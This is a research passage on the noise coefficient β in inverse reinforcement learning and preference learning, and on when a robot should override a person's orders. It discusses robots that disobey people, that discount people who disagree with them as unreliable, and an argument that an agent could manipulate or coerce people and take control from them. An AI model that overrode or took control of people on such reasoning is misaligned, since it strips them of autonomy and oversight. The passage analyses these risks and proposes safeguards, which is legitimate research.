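When actions have later consequences, doubling θ doubles the reward of every course of action without changing which is best, so it also doubles $Q$. β and θ therefore still enter the likelihood only through their product, but the calculation is harder. In the repeated game, the log-likelihood has no separate peaks, so a search that keeps moving uphill will find the maximum. This guarantee no longer holds in sequential tasks because, as Choi and Kim prove, optimal values are convex in the reward. Two robots that assume different values of β might then settle on different peaks, although their highest peaks lead to the same behaviour.

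Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a broader result for sequential tasks with unlimited data. A learner that assumes the wrong β still correctly ranks all policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each state. No other error in the Boltzmann model preserves the full ranking. A learner that only has to identify the best policies can do so for any person who gives every order with some probability and the best order most often. But these results assume that the learner can represent the reward that its model needs to explain the person's behaviour. The car with two hypotheses can't, because its list contains no rescaled version of either.

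The discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Skalse and Abate find that a learner can misidentify the best policy if it has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions change the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also finds that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β but no error in the discount factor. Even with a perfect model of the person, a reward learned under one set of dynamics need not recommend the right behaviour under another, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A car could learn what its owner wants on dry roads and still misjudge what she wants on snow, unless its designers had narrowed down the possible rewards enough to rule this out.

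A β that changes from one order to the next is a more ordinary problem. The error cancels as before if the robot gets every β wrong by the same factor, but not if it gets their ratios wrong. Suppose a passenger values speed and comfort equally. Her morning orders affect only speed and have a β of 2, while her evening orders affect only comfort and have a β of 0.5. A robot that assumes a constant β will eventually conclude that she values speed four times as much as comfort. If she then orders an extra 2 units of comfort over 1 unit of speed, the robot wrongly overrides her.

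The same thing can happen when several people with different β give orders to one robot. *Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models* (2020) notes that estimates from choice data can be biased if the analyst ignores that some people choose more noisily than others. Neither experience nor a prior on θ removes this bias, because the error is in how the robot weighs one order against another.

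### Choosing between the estimates

Milli and colleagues take Theorems 4 and 5 as reasons to prefer maximum likelihood even when a robot could compute the posterior mean. Their argument is strongest when designers distrust the prior. In the 90% example with a β of 0.5, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order. It therefore avoids the loss that the posterior-mean robot causes if only half of the people are better off with A, but misses the gain from overriding if the prior is right.

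But a robot that is unaffected by β also can't use it when the designers know its value. The maximum-likelihood car would respond to a first press of the manual-driving button the same way whether the owner or her child pressed it. It could discount the child's order if it also had orders from the owner and a higher β for her, because the ratio of the two β values affects the estimate. With only the child's order, it would hand over control. It should refuse because almost nobody wants a toddler to drive, but maximum-likelihood inference ignores that prior knowledge.

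Designers can use some of what they know about θ and still keep the indifference to β if they restrict θ in ways that don't depend on its scale, for example by requiring that safety count at least ten times as much as speed. If θ satisfies this rule, so does every positive multiple of it, so the proof of Theorem 5 still works. Such a rule can express firm knowledge about relative importance, but not a belief the robot holds with 90% confidence. The robot will also override any order that only a forbidden θ would justify.

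## Setting the coefficient by default or by calibration

A posterior-mean robot needs a value of β to interpret its first order, and its designers usually choose one without measuring anything. Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work on reward learning either leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or picks a value by rule of thumb and uses it for every kind of feedback. The β of 0.5 in Milli and colleagues' simulations is one such hand-picked value.

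### Fixed values

Preference learning for language models mostly sets β to 1. People compare two answers, and developers train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict their choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, the noisy-choice formula with two options. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, β is 1 in this formula unless someone adds a coefficient.

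*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also simulates people's preferences with a β of 1, then tests lower values, which make the simulated people noisier. If β is halved, they label a pair that they would have labelled correctly 90% of the time correctly only 75% of the time. In a small gridworld, the paper's method for correcting flawed reward functions worked as well at a β of 0.91 as at 1, but worse at 0.5.

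The meaning of a β of 1 depends on the units of reward, so it is not a neutral choice. Designers who have to pick β by hand could use the result of Jeon and colleagues to start from the average loss they expect from a person's mistakes.

The fixed value of β matters much less if training can also change the scale of the reward model's scores. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes language models trained on simulated preferences that favoured a biased answer over the correct one three times out of four. The models gave the correct answer about 2% of the time whether β was fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. We would expect this if training simply rescales the scores to offset a change in β.

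Some researchers add a fixed rate of random answers instead of adjusting β. The survey cites a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which assumes that people follow the noisy-choice formula 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random. Given two options, such a person chooses the better one at most 95% of the time, however much is at stake. One order can then shift the robot's odds by at most a factor of 19, so a robot that is 99% sure of A will override a first order for B at any β.

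### Calibrating with a known reward

To measure β, designers can give a person a goal they already know and see how well she pursues it. Suppose they ask her to act as if the reward were $r'$, and she responds to the $i$-th question by choosing $c_i$ from the options $\mathcal{C}_i$. The maximum-likelihood estimate of β is

$$\hat\beta=\arg\max_\beta\sum_i\Big[\beta\,r'(c_i)-\ln\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_i}\exp\big(\beta\,r'(c)\big)\Big]$$

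Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\hat\beta$ is the value at which the model predicts the same average reward as she achieved. If she orders the better of two actions in 15 of 20 trials, and the actions differ by 2 units of reward, $\hat\beta$ is ln(15/5)/2, or about 0.55.

Calibration questions can be too easy. If a person answers all 20 questions correctly, the likelihood keeps rising with β and the estimate is infinite. When the two options in each question differ in value by 2 units, a person with a β of 2 would get all 20 right about 70% of the time, and the robot would then treat her as infallible. With a difference of half a unit, she would almost never get all 20 right, but the estimate would still have a standard error of about 1. Longer responses, such as demonstrations, help because each one contains many choices.

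Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on simulated people in 10-by-10 grids with tiles of four colours. A reward function assigns a value to each colour, and the four values form a unit vector. The robot considers 1,000 such vectors. A simulated person first gives five responses for each of four known rewards, and the robot fits β to these 20 responses. The person then gives five responses for a reward that the robot doesn't know, and the robot acts on the posterior mean.

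They compared this robot with one that assumes a β of 1 and one that knows the true β. Their main measure is regret, scaled so that 0 means the robot does as well as if it knew the reward, and 1 means it does no better than a robot that moves at random. They ran the comparison separately for three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person chooses | Fitted β against a default of 1, very noisy simulated people | Same comparison, seven real people |
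|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A move at each step | Lower regret | Lower regret (p = 0.02) |
| Comparison | One of two trajectories | Lower regret | No clear difference (p = 0.34) |
| Emergency stop | When to stop a planned trajectory | Lower regret | Not tested |

In the simulations, the fitted values of β were off by only about 0.05 on average, and the robot that used them did about as well as the one that knew the true β. The robot that used the default did clearly worse when people were much noisier than the default implied. When people were more reliable than that, regret hardly changed, but the robot's estimates of the reward values became less accurate.

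None of these kinds of feedback is a verbal order. The emergency stop comes closest, since the person interrupts the robot to tell it what to do, but she can only choose when it stops. The formula for a move in a demonstration is nearly the same as the one for an order, but the person makes the move herself, so the robot has no chance to disobey. The user study left out emergency stops, so all the evidence on them comes from simulated people.

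### When the errors are not random

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people give too little weight to later rewards, people with an "extremal" bias judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment, and optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes. All of them choose with a β of 1, applied to their distorted values. The default of 1 therefore matches their random noise, and any benefit from fitting β must come from partly compensating for the bias.

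When the robot learned from demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret with myopic and extremal people but not with optimists. With simulated people who were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the fitted β, compared with 0.05 for a robot given their exact biases. Fitting β also helped when the robot learned from myopic people's comparisons, but it made little difference when the robot learned from their emergency stops.

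Calibration works poorly for optimists partly because the best-fitting β varies from one reward to another, so a value measured on the calibration rewards doesn't carry over well. A strong bias can also make people behave in a way that all candidate rewards explain about equally well, as happened with extreme optimism and extreme myopia. The robot then can't recover the reward by adjusting β, however much calibration data it has.

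### Choosing what to ask

A robot that can choose between kinds of feedback also needs β to decide which kind to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative kind only if the person is fairly reliable. A demonstration can reveal more because she chooses from everything she could have done, but at a low β she is likely to pick one of the many options that reveal little about her reward, whereas a comparison can leave those options out.

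In one simulation, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. The default of 1 did harm mainly by leading the robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In another simulation, the robot assumed a β of 10 for every kind of feedback, while the true values were between 0.1 and 1. It mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the right kind, but treated them as far more reliable than they were.

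### The user study

The seven participants were between 21 and 58 years old. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, which were shown on screen as points per colour. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the responses for four of the rewards and tested the robot on the fifth, which gave 35 trials. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the participant did nothing. The comparisons had no time limit.

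Fitting β had the clearest benefit when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). When participants gave only comparisons, their choices were close to optimal, so a fitted β could improve little. These results are encouraging, but the 35 trials came from seven people and so are not independent observations. The study also shows that calibration helps when one kind of feedback is much harder to give than another, but the orders a person gives a robot at home may not differ this much in difficulty.

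People may also pursue an assigned goal more or less carefully than their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires designers to "incept" a reward into someone's head, and that this may be difficult outside the laboratory. A car's owner might play a calibration game carelessly but give careful orders on an icy road, or the reverse. The game's reward and the robot's reward must also use the same units, since a β measured in game points has no clear meaning for a reward that includes the risk of a crash.

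### Why a low β looked safer

From these results, Ghosal and colleagues conclude that designers who can't estimate β well should err on the low side. They support this advice with three propositions, but only the third holds as stated.

The proof of Proposition 1 leaves out the denominator of the noisy-choice formula, so it doesn't establish the claim that if the person never makes mistakes, her true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes. If the claim were true, a β that is too low would do no harm with such a person. But suppose there are two candidate rewards, and B is better than A by 2 units under the true one and by 10 under the other. She correctly orders B. At any finite β above zero, this order is more probable under the other reward, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is wrong. The error doesn't matter for this choice, since B is better under both rewards,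 but the two could rank other options differently.

Proposition 2, that the robot becomes more confident as its assumed β rises, doesn't hold for the robot that starts out 90% sure of A. It can fail even with the uniform prior that the proof assumes, because the proof compares only β = 0 with the limit of very large β. With candidate gaps of 2 and 10, the robot's belief that the gap is 10 rises from 0.50 at β = 0 to 0.60 at β = 0.3, then falls back towards 0.50 because a very reliable person would order B under both rewards.

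By Proposition 3, if the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by $g$, her choice has probability at most $e^{-\beta g}$ under the true reward. A robot that assumes too high a $\beta$ can therefore nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake, which is the best theoretical reason for preferring a low value.

These results are consistent with Theorem 5 of Milli and colleagues, by which a wrong β doesn't change what a maximum-likelihood robot does, because that robot can make up for the error by rescaling θ. Ghosal and colleagues' robot can't rescale θ, because its 1,000 candidates all have length 1. It also acts on a posterior mean, which is sensitive to β by the same theorem. Calibration is therefore worth the effort for robots with a prior or a fixed list of candidates, but it does little for a robot that has neither and takes orders from one person whose reliability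 is constant.

### Cautious learning and obedience

The advice to assume a low β conflicts with the aim of making robots err on the side of obedience, because a low β keeps a robot close to its prior. A robot that starts with a uniform prior, as in Proposition 2, stays uncertain and can still learn from later feedback. But if its prior puts 90% on A, it still favors A strongly after a person orders B, and it overrides the order.

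The table shows both errors for a first order in the two-action example, where the better action is worth 2 and the other 0. The robot is 90% sure that A is better in every row. That confidence is justified in the fourth column, where A is better for 90% of the people the robot serves, but not in the last column, where A is better for only half of them.

| True β | Assumed β | Response to an order for B | Average reward, prior correct | Average reward, prior wrong |
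|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Overrides | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Obeys | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Overrides | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | Obeys | 1.96 | 1.96 |

With a correct prior, overestimating β is the worse error, which agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' advice. With the wrong prior, underestimating β loses 0.96, while overestimating it gains 0.46 because the robot no longer acts on that prior. The two errors are equally harmful if A is better for about 86% of people, so underestimating becomes the worse error if the robot's 90% confidence is more than about four points too high.

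Average reward also doesn't show how often the robot is wrong to disobey. If the robot assumes a β of 0.5 when the person's is 2, it overrides about 11% of her first orders even when its prior is correct. Six out of seven of the overridden orders were right. She would have good reason to complain, although she loses only 0.16 units per order on average.

Designers could get some of both kinds of protection by letting the robot learn with a low β but obey blindly for the first few rounds, as Milli and colleagues suggest for robots whose model may be wrong. After those rounds, a reliable person who prefers B will usually have given enough orders to outweigh the prior, so the robot would seldom override her. But the robot would also carry out an unreliable person's mistakes during those rounds, which may be acceptable for a robot that makes coffee but not for a car with a child at the controls.

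### Fitting β to what observers expect

Another way to choose β is to find the value that best explains how people interpret each other's behaviour. Ying, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, showed 120 participants animations of a human and a robot working together to reach one of four gems. Half the participants also saw an instruction from the human, such as a request to unlock the blue door. At several points, participants selected the gems they thought the team might be trying to reach.

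The researchers compared these judgements with those of a Bayesian model that assumes a noisily rational team. They tried temperatures (1/β) from 0.0625 to 16, doubling each time, and 1.0 gave the best overall fit. At that value, the correlation between the model's judgements and the participants' average was 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without. Many other temperatures fitted nearly as well, and the best one without instructions was 2 (β = 0.5).

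The best value of β matches the usual default of 1 mostly by coincidence. In this model, β applies to the lengths of the team's plans, so its best value would have been different if the researchers had measured plans in seconds.

The fitted value describes the noise in the team's movements. It doesn't measure how reliable orders are, because the model derives the instruction from a plan without noise. Because the researchers wrote the animations themselves, the fit measures how much error observers expect, not how much people actually make. A robot with this β would interpret actions roughly as a human onlooker does, which might make it more predictable but wouldn't necessarily make its interpretations correct.

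### Measuring the reliability of annotators

Companies that pay people to compare language models' answers can't see how carefully each person works, so they have a reason to measure reliability. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose a method close to calibration with a known reward. The company mixes in "golden questions" with known answers, estimates each annotator's reliability by maximum likelihood, and pays a bonus to those who pass a test. In one version of their model, the reliability is a β between 0 and 1.

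They argue that golden questions should have very certain answers, because when the answer is doubtful, a careful annotator with unusual tastes looks the same as a careless one. But questions with very certain answers are also easy. If a person with a β of 1 gets a question right 95% of the time, a person with a β of 0.5 gets it right 81% of the time and one with a β of 2 gets it right 99.7% of the time. Such questions help identify careless annotators but make it hard to tell good ones from excellent ones.

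Golden questions should also look like the other questions. In an experiment with 90 annotators, Liu and colleagues compared golden questions taken from a preference dataset with obvious attention checks that told people which answer to select. Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one, and the gap was larger when the golden questions came from the dataset than when they were attention checks. The experiment sorted people into two groups but did not estimate a β for each.

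People may also change how carefully they work when they know they are being measured. In Liu and colleagues' theory, annotators reduce their effort until they only just pass the test, so adding golden questions improves the test far more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. A robot's owner has no bonus to earn, but she might still take more care during a calibration session than when she is busy, and the robot would then overestimate her β. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) suggest in *RLHF-Blender* repeating the calibration or mixing known-reward questions into normal use. They expect β to vary with the task, the kind of feedback, the person and the stage of training, but they present software for studying this rather than results.

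*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each comparison its own β. A language model estimates how likely the preferred answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, and a higher estimate means a lower β. On the data where every fixed β led to about 2% correct answers, this method reached 68%, compared with 42% for the model before any training. Answer accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases that the language model judged correctly more than 85% of the time, but barely changed for those where it did little better than guess.

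The biased labels in this experiment were simulated, and the method still needed some known answers to tune its settings. The method also raises the same question as a robot that overrides orders, because the judging model determines which of a person's stated preferences to discount. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, but defends the method on the grounds that it targets errors psychologists have documented for decades.

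Known answers are hard to find when people are expressing tastes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on consistency instead, for example on whether they give the same answer when a question is repeated, reworded or shown with its options in a different order. Developers would then give less weight to inconsistent annotators. This can detect careless answers without a calibration reward, but someone who misunderstands the task in the same way every time would get a perfect score. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tries to handle such people by learning a trust value for each expert along with the reward. If the value is negative, the system reverses that expert's preferences.

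## Inferring the coefficient and the preferences together

For most orders, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a robot can't use them as calibration questions. It can still learn about β from them if it treats β as a second unknown and updates its beliefs about β and θ together:

$$P(\beta,\theta\mid s,o)\propto P(o\mid s,\theta,\beta)\,P(\beta,\theta)$$

The robot sums the joint probability of θ and β over all values of β to get the probability of each θ, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, as before. It is still a posterior-mean robot, so its autonomy advantage can't be negative if its prior over both unknowns is correct. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β on known rewards for simplicity, but they mention this kind of averaging over an unknown reward as an alternative for practical use.

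### One order, two unknowns

Suppose again that the robot assigns a 90% probability to A being better than B by 2 units, and 10% to B being better by 2. This time it doesn't know how reliable the human is. It thinks her β is equally likely to be 0.25 or 2, independently of what she wants. These numbers are also invented. After she orders B, the robot's beliefs are:

| | Unreliable (β = 0.25) | Reliable (β = 2) | Total |
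|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| B is better | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1 |

The robot still favours A, so it overrides her. Its belief that she is unreliable has also risen from 0.50 to 0.78, because a reliable person would rarely order B if A were better, and the robot was already fairly sure that A was better. If she had ordered A, that belief would have fallen to 0.40.

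A robot that fixes β at the average of the two values, 1.125, ends up with a belief in A of 0.49 and narrowly obeys. The robot obeys a first order only if the chance that she orders the better action exceeds its own 90% confidence. At a β of 1.125, that chance is 90.5%. The robot that is uncertain about β instead averages the chances at the two values, 62% at a β of 0.25 and 98% at a β of 2, and gets 80%. This average is lower because the chance rises steeply at low β and then flattens out. For this order, uncertainty about β has the same effect as a fixed β of about 0.70.

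If the robot's prior is right, overriding earns an average reward of 1.80, compared with 1.60 for obeying. Overriding earns less than obeying if A is actually better for fewer than 80% of the people the robot serves.

### When disagreement counts against the person

The human can win the robot over by repeating herself. If the same choice comes up again and she orders B a second time, the robot's belief in A falls to 0.49 and it obeys. After a third order for B, its belief that she is unreliable is down to 0.43, lower than at the start, because an unreliable person would probably have contradicted herself by then. (This assumes that she decides afresh each time.)

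She fares worse if she disagrees with the robot about a series of different things. Suppose each new choice has the same structure, with the robot 90% sure of its own favourite, and her preferences in one choice reveal nothing about those in the next.

| Disagreement | Belief that she is unreliable | Belief that the robot's favourite is better |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.93 | 0.79 |
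| Third | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Each time she disagrees with the robot, it discounts her next disagreement more heavily. She would have to agree with it about ten times to undo the effect of these three disagreements on its estimate of her rationality.

If the robot's prior is right, this reasoning is sound, because someone who keeps ordering things that almost nobody wants is probably making mistakes. But a careful person with unusual tastes looks much the same to the robot. If she prefers the unexpected option every time and has a β of 2, she will disagree with the robot in 98% of choices. The robot will conclude that her β is 0.25, although a person with that β would disagree only 40% of the time. It can't find a better explanation because it treats her preferences in different choices as unrelated.

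A better prior would help. If the robot gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that she differs from its expectations on everything, it obeys the fifth such order. This protects people whose unusual tastes the designers at least roughly anticipated.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, draw a more worrying conclusion from the argument that robots should sometimes disobey. They consider an agent that can act for a person and can also change what she does, through manipulation or even coercion. If she isn't fully rational, the agent can expect to increase her reward by making her behave like someone who is. An agent that best served her preferences would therefore take control away from her. They admit that their formalism leaves out her mental integrity and self-determination.

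The robot in the supervision game can't do this, since it only chooses which action to execute. But a more capable robot that inferred β from disagreement would see the most reason to take control of the people who disagreed with it most.

### Limiting the discount

One remedy is to learn β from neutral tasks, where the robot and the human agree on the right answer. If she first answers three such questions correctly, each with a gap of 2 units, the robot's belief that she is unreliable falls from 0.50 to 0.20. It then obeys her first order for B, with a belief in A of 0.47.

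Designers could go further and let the robot revise β only on neutral tasks. If it had no neutral answers, it would still override her first order for B. But its belief in the action it favours would stay at 0.69 at each new disagreement instead of climbing to 0.83. The robot would lose some evidence about her reliability, and it would have to assume that people are about as careful with contested choices as with neutral ones.

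Another remedy is a floor on β, a value below which the robot never lets its estimate fall. With a floor of 0.5 in place of 0.25, the robot still overrides her first order for B, but if she keeps repeating it, the robot must obey by the third, however low its estimate would otherwise fall. The floor would have to be about 0.75 for the robot to obey the first order. A floor suits an adult whom the designers have reason to trust, but it would be dangerous for a car that a toddler can reach, because the car could never learn that the toddler's orders are close to random.

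The robot can also ask the human questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the ability to tell preferences from noise by asking questions as an advantage of interactive feedback. In the example, asking the human once to confirm her order for B is worth only 0.03 units, because her confirmation would leave the robot almost indifferent. Asking twice is worth 0.27. After three disagreements about different things, a single confirmation could no longer change what the robot does, because it discounts her answers as well as her orders. Questions therefore help most before the robot has come to see her as unreliable.

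The robot's choice of question may also matter. A confirmation only shows that she didn't slip. If she explains that she wants B because the noise of A wakes the baby, the robot learns a reason that a random mistake would be very unlikely to produce.

### What has to be fixed first

The robot could learn about β in these examples because the gap was 2 units under both hypotheses. If it doesn't know the gap either, it can learn only the product of β and the gap from her orders, and its estimate of each depends on its prior.

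The survey's claim that identifying β requires a calibration reward is slightly too strong, because fixing the scale of rewards also works. For example, Ghosal and colleagues' candidate rewards all have length 1, so a robot that used them could in principle estimate β from ordinary feedback. But fixing the scale changes what β means. If the robot assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong, a person who hardly cares which route the car takes will look careless.

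The survey cites *Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model* (Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2019) for this point, but its main text concerns a related ambiguity. In the paper's model, a person picks each option with probability proportional to a positive score, so multiplying all the scores by the same constant doesn't change the probabilities. Bengs and Hüllermeier remove this ambiguity by setting the highest score to 1. In the noisy-choice formula, the score is the exponential of β times the value, so multiplying every score by a constant is the same as adding a constant to every value. Setting the highest score to 1 therefore fixes the zero point of the reward scale but not its unit, and doesn't separate β from the scale of θ.

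Other ambiguities remain even when the scale is fixed. According to the survey, Knox and colleagues (2024) describe three situations in which comparisons between trajectories fail to identify the reward if people judge a trajectory by its total reward, but not if they judge it by regret, meaning how far each step falls short of the best step available. The model of orders already has the regret form, because subtracting the value of the best action from every $Q$ leaves the odds between orders unchanged.

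The sign of β is also ambiguous. A person with a β of 0.5 who prefers A gives the same orders as a person with a β of −0.5 who prefers B, because the second person tends to order whatever is worse for her. The noisy-choice model rules her out by assuming that β is never negative, which is sensible but which orders can't confirm.

### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann show how far this problem extends without the noisy-choice model. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, everything that turns her preferences into behaviour, including her biases. Her behaviour is $p(R)$. The robot knows this behaviour for every possible situation and has to work out $p$ and $R$ from it.

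The robot can't infer the human's reward function from behaviour alone, because for any reward function $R$, some planner would produce the behaviour that the robot sees. If the robot makes no further assumptions, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

The usual response in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Each would lead a robot to respond differently to a person's orders.

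| Explanation of her orders | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| She values nothing and gives these orders anyway | Anything, since no action is better than another |
| She is perfectly rational and values exactly what she orders | Obey every order |
| She is perfectly irrational and values anything except what she orders | Disobey every order |

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also gives a competing explanation of about the same complexity, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

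The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, not a result of the proof. The paper supports it by pointing out how much detail an accurate account of human bias would need. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to explain why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is plausible but informal, and it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

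Yet people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think that a small set of them, combined with enough data, might be enough to infer preferences. They also see promise in a method that starts from noisy rationality and then adjusts a flexible planner to fit a person's systematic errors.

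On this view, the noisy-choice model is one such set of assumptions, and a strong one. The theorem shows that a robot can't justify these assumptions from orders alone, and that if it drops them it needs others in their place, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are false.

Asking the person questions may help in practice, but the theorem still applies. The robot in the theorem already knows everything the person would do in any situation, including how she would answer every question. It can learn about her values from her answers only if it assumes something about how honest and well informed she is.

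A more promising approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who has a strong hand at poker, bets against Bob. She may want his money and believe, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confident manner, that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same bet. If we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, we could tell which she wanted. For a human Alice, this would require knowing which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, which is itself a hard problem.

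### Reliability that varies by person and by question

If several people want the same thing, a robot can compare their reliability without knowing the scale of θ. Suppose two owners face the same choice between A and B many times, and one orders A 73% of the time while the other orders it 88% of the time. The second owner's β is then twice the first's. But if their tastes differ, the robot may mistake a weaker preference for carelessness.

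Such differences are common. The survey reports that researchers who compared summaries for a 2020 project agreed only about 73% of the time. If they all had the same taste and the same error rate, each would have been right about 84% of the time. The same level of agreement could also arise if they chose carefully but liked different summaries. Asking each person the same question twice would help distinguish the two cases.

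Some work on learning from several teachers avoids the problem by assuming that the learner already knows each person's β. The survey describes one such method, from Freedman and colleagues in 2023, which then decides when to pay for a person's opinion. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* instead learns each expert's reliability. Like any method that can treat an expert's preferences as reversed, it needs an anchor, such as one expert known to be reliable, because reversing every expert and the reward together leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Both methods learn from preferences between options, not from orders to a robot that might disobey.

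A person can also be reliable about some things and not others. A car's owner may know exactly how warm she likes the cabin but have little idea how hard to brake on ice. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) makes β depend on the question, so each teacher is less reliable outside their area of expertise.

They tested how much this matters with four simulated teachers, who compared trajectories in two standard control tasks. In one condition the learning algorithm picked a teacher at random for each question, and in the other it picked the teacher with the highest β for that question. The table shows the average final reward and standard deviation over five runs.

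| Task | Random teacher | Most reliable teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 396 ± 338 | 756 ± 334 |
| Making a simulated body walk | 259 ± 186 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement in walking is clear. In the balancing task, the results varied so much between runs that five runs are too few to tell whether performance improved. Some questions fell outside every teacher's expertise. When the algorithm avoided these by asking about pairs of similar trajectories, the walking score rose to 950, but the balancing score fell to 580, possibly because questions about similar trajectories are often uninformative.

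These scores show what a learner could gain if it knew how reliable each teacher was on each subject. The algorithm used the teachers' true β values, which would be unknown for real people, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that early attempts to solve the problem without those values suggest that it is hard. They tested comparisons rather than orders, with no human participants.

If β can take any value for each question, the robot can learn from repeated orders which action a person prefers, but not by how much, because some β would explain the orders for any gap in value between the actions. To learn the size of the gap, the robot needs to constrain β, for example by assuming that the person is similarly reliable on similar questions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* constrains β using a language model's estimates of bias, but only for comparisons between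 answers, not for orders.

How long a person takes to decide might provide some of the missing information. In the diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. If $v$ is the average speed at which evidence for the better option accumulates, $a$ is the height of the threshold and the noise has unit variance, then

$$\text{odds of choosing the better option}=e^{2av},\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

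The odds have the same form as in the noisy-choice model, with $2av$ in place of $\beta d$. Only the product of $a$ and $v$ can be inferred from choices alone, but the average time also depends on their ratio. For example, a person with $a=1$ and $v=1$ and a person with $a=2$ and $v=0.5$ both choose correctly 88% of the time, but the second takes four times as long on average. This suggests that she finds the choice harder and makes up for it by taking more care.

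This is harder to apply to orders than to laboratory choices, where the experimenter decides when the options appear. A passenger who tells the car to turn left may have decided a second ago or before she got in. Her order may also be slow only because she was talking to someone else.

### Reliability that changes over time

People become tired, distracted or more experienced, so β can also drift. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) estimates a drifting β while a small drone flies around a walking person. The drone predicts that the person will walk fairly directly to a goal. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities at every step. Between updates, it moves the probabilities slightly towards each other so that older observations gradually lose influence. If the person's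 goal is also uncertain, the drone can use the joint update over β and θ.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the drone that estimated β with two others that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and one at 10.

| What the drone's model left out | Result of estimating β |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About as safe and as fast as the fixed values |
| A coffee spill that the person walked around | Kept a greater distance and arrived sooner |
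| One of the person's goals | Kept a similar distance and arrived several seconds sooner |

The walks are real human movements, so they are stronger evidence than a simulation of noisy choices. But nobody gave the drone orders, and nobody could react to it because the walks were recordings.

Forgetting old observations would be useful for orders too, because the robot wouldn't keep rating a person as unreliable for having disagreed with it last month. But it doesn't tell the robot why her orders have changed. The survey lists several reasons why people's answers shift over a series of questions: they get used to the task, they put in more or less effort, and their preferences may change. Only some of these call for a different β, and the survey treats how β varies with fatigue as an open problem.

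The two kinds of robot also respond differently to a low β. Fisac and colleagues interpret β as confidence in the drone's model, not as a measure of the person's rationality. The people who walked around the coffee spill were behaving sensibly, and the error was in the drone's model. When the estimate of β falls, the drone predicts less precisely and gives the person more room, whereas a posterior-mean robot relies more on its prior and overrides more orders. It does so even though a low β may only mean that its model leaves out something the person cares about.

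## Human errors that the noisy-choice model gets wrong

A good estimate of β doesn't help much if a person's mistakes don't follow the noisy-choice formula. The formula assumes that mistakes are random and become exponentially rarer as their consequences get worse. Either assumption can fail, and the second matters most when an order might do serious harm.

### Costly mistakes

Suppose a person chooses between two actions whose values differ by $d$. Her expected loss from ordering the wrong one is $d$ times the probability of a mistake:

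$$L(d)=\frac{d}{1+e^{\beta d}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{x}{1+e^{x}},\qquad x=\beta d$$

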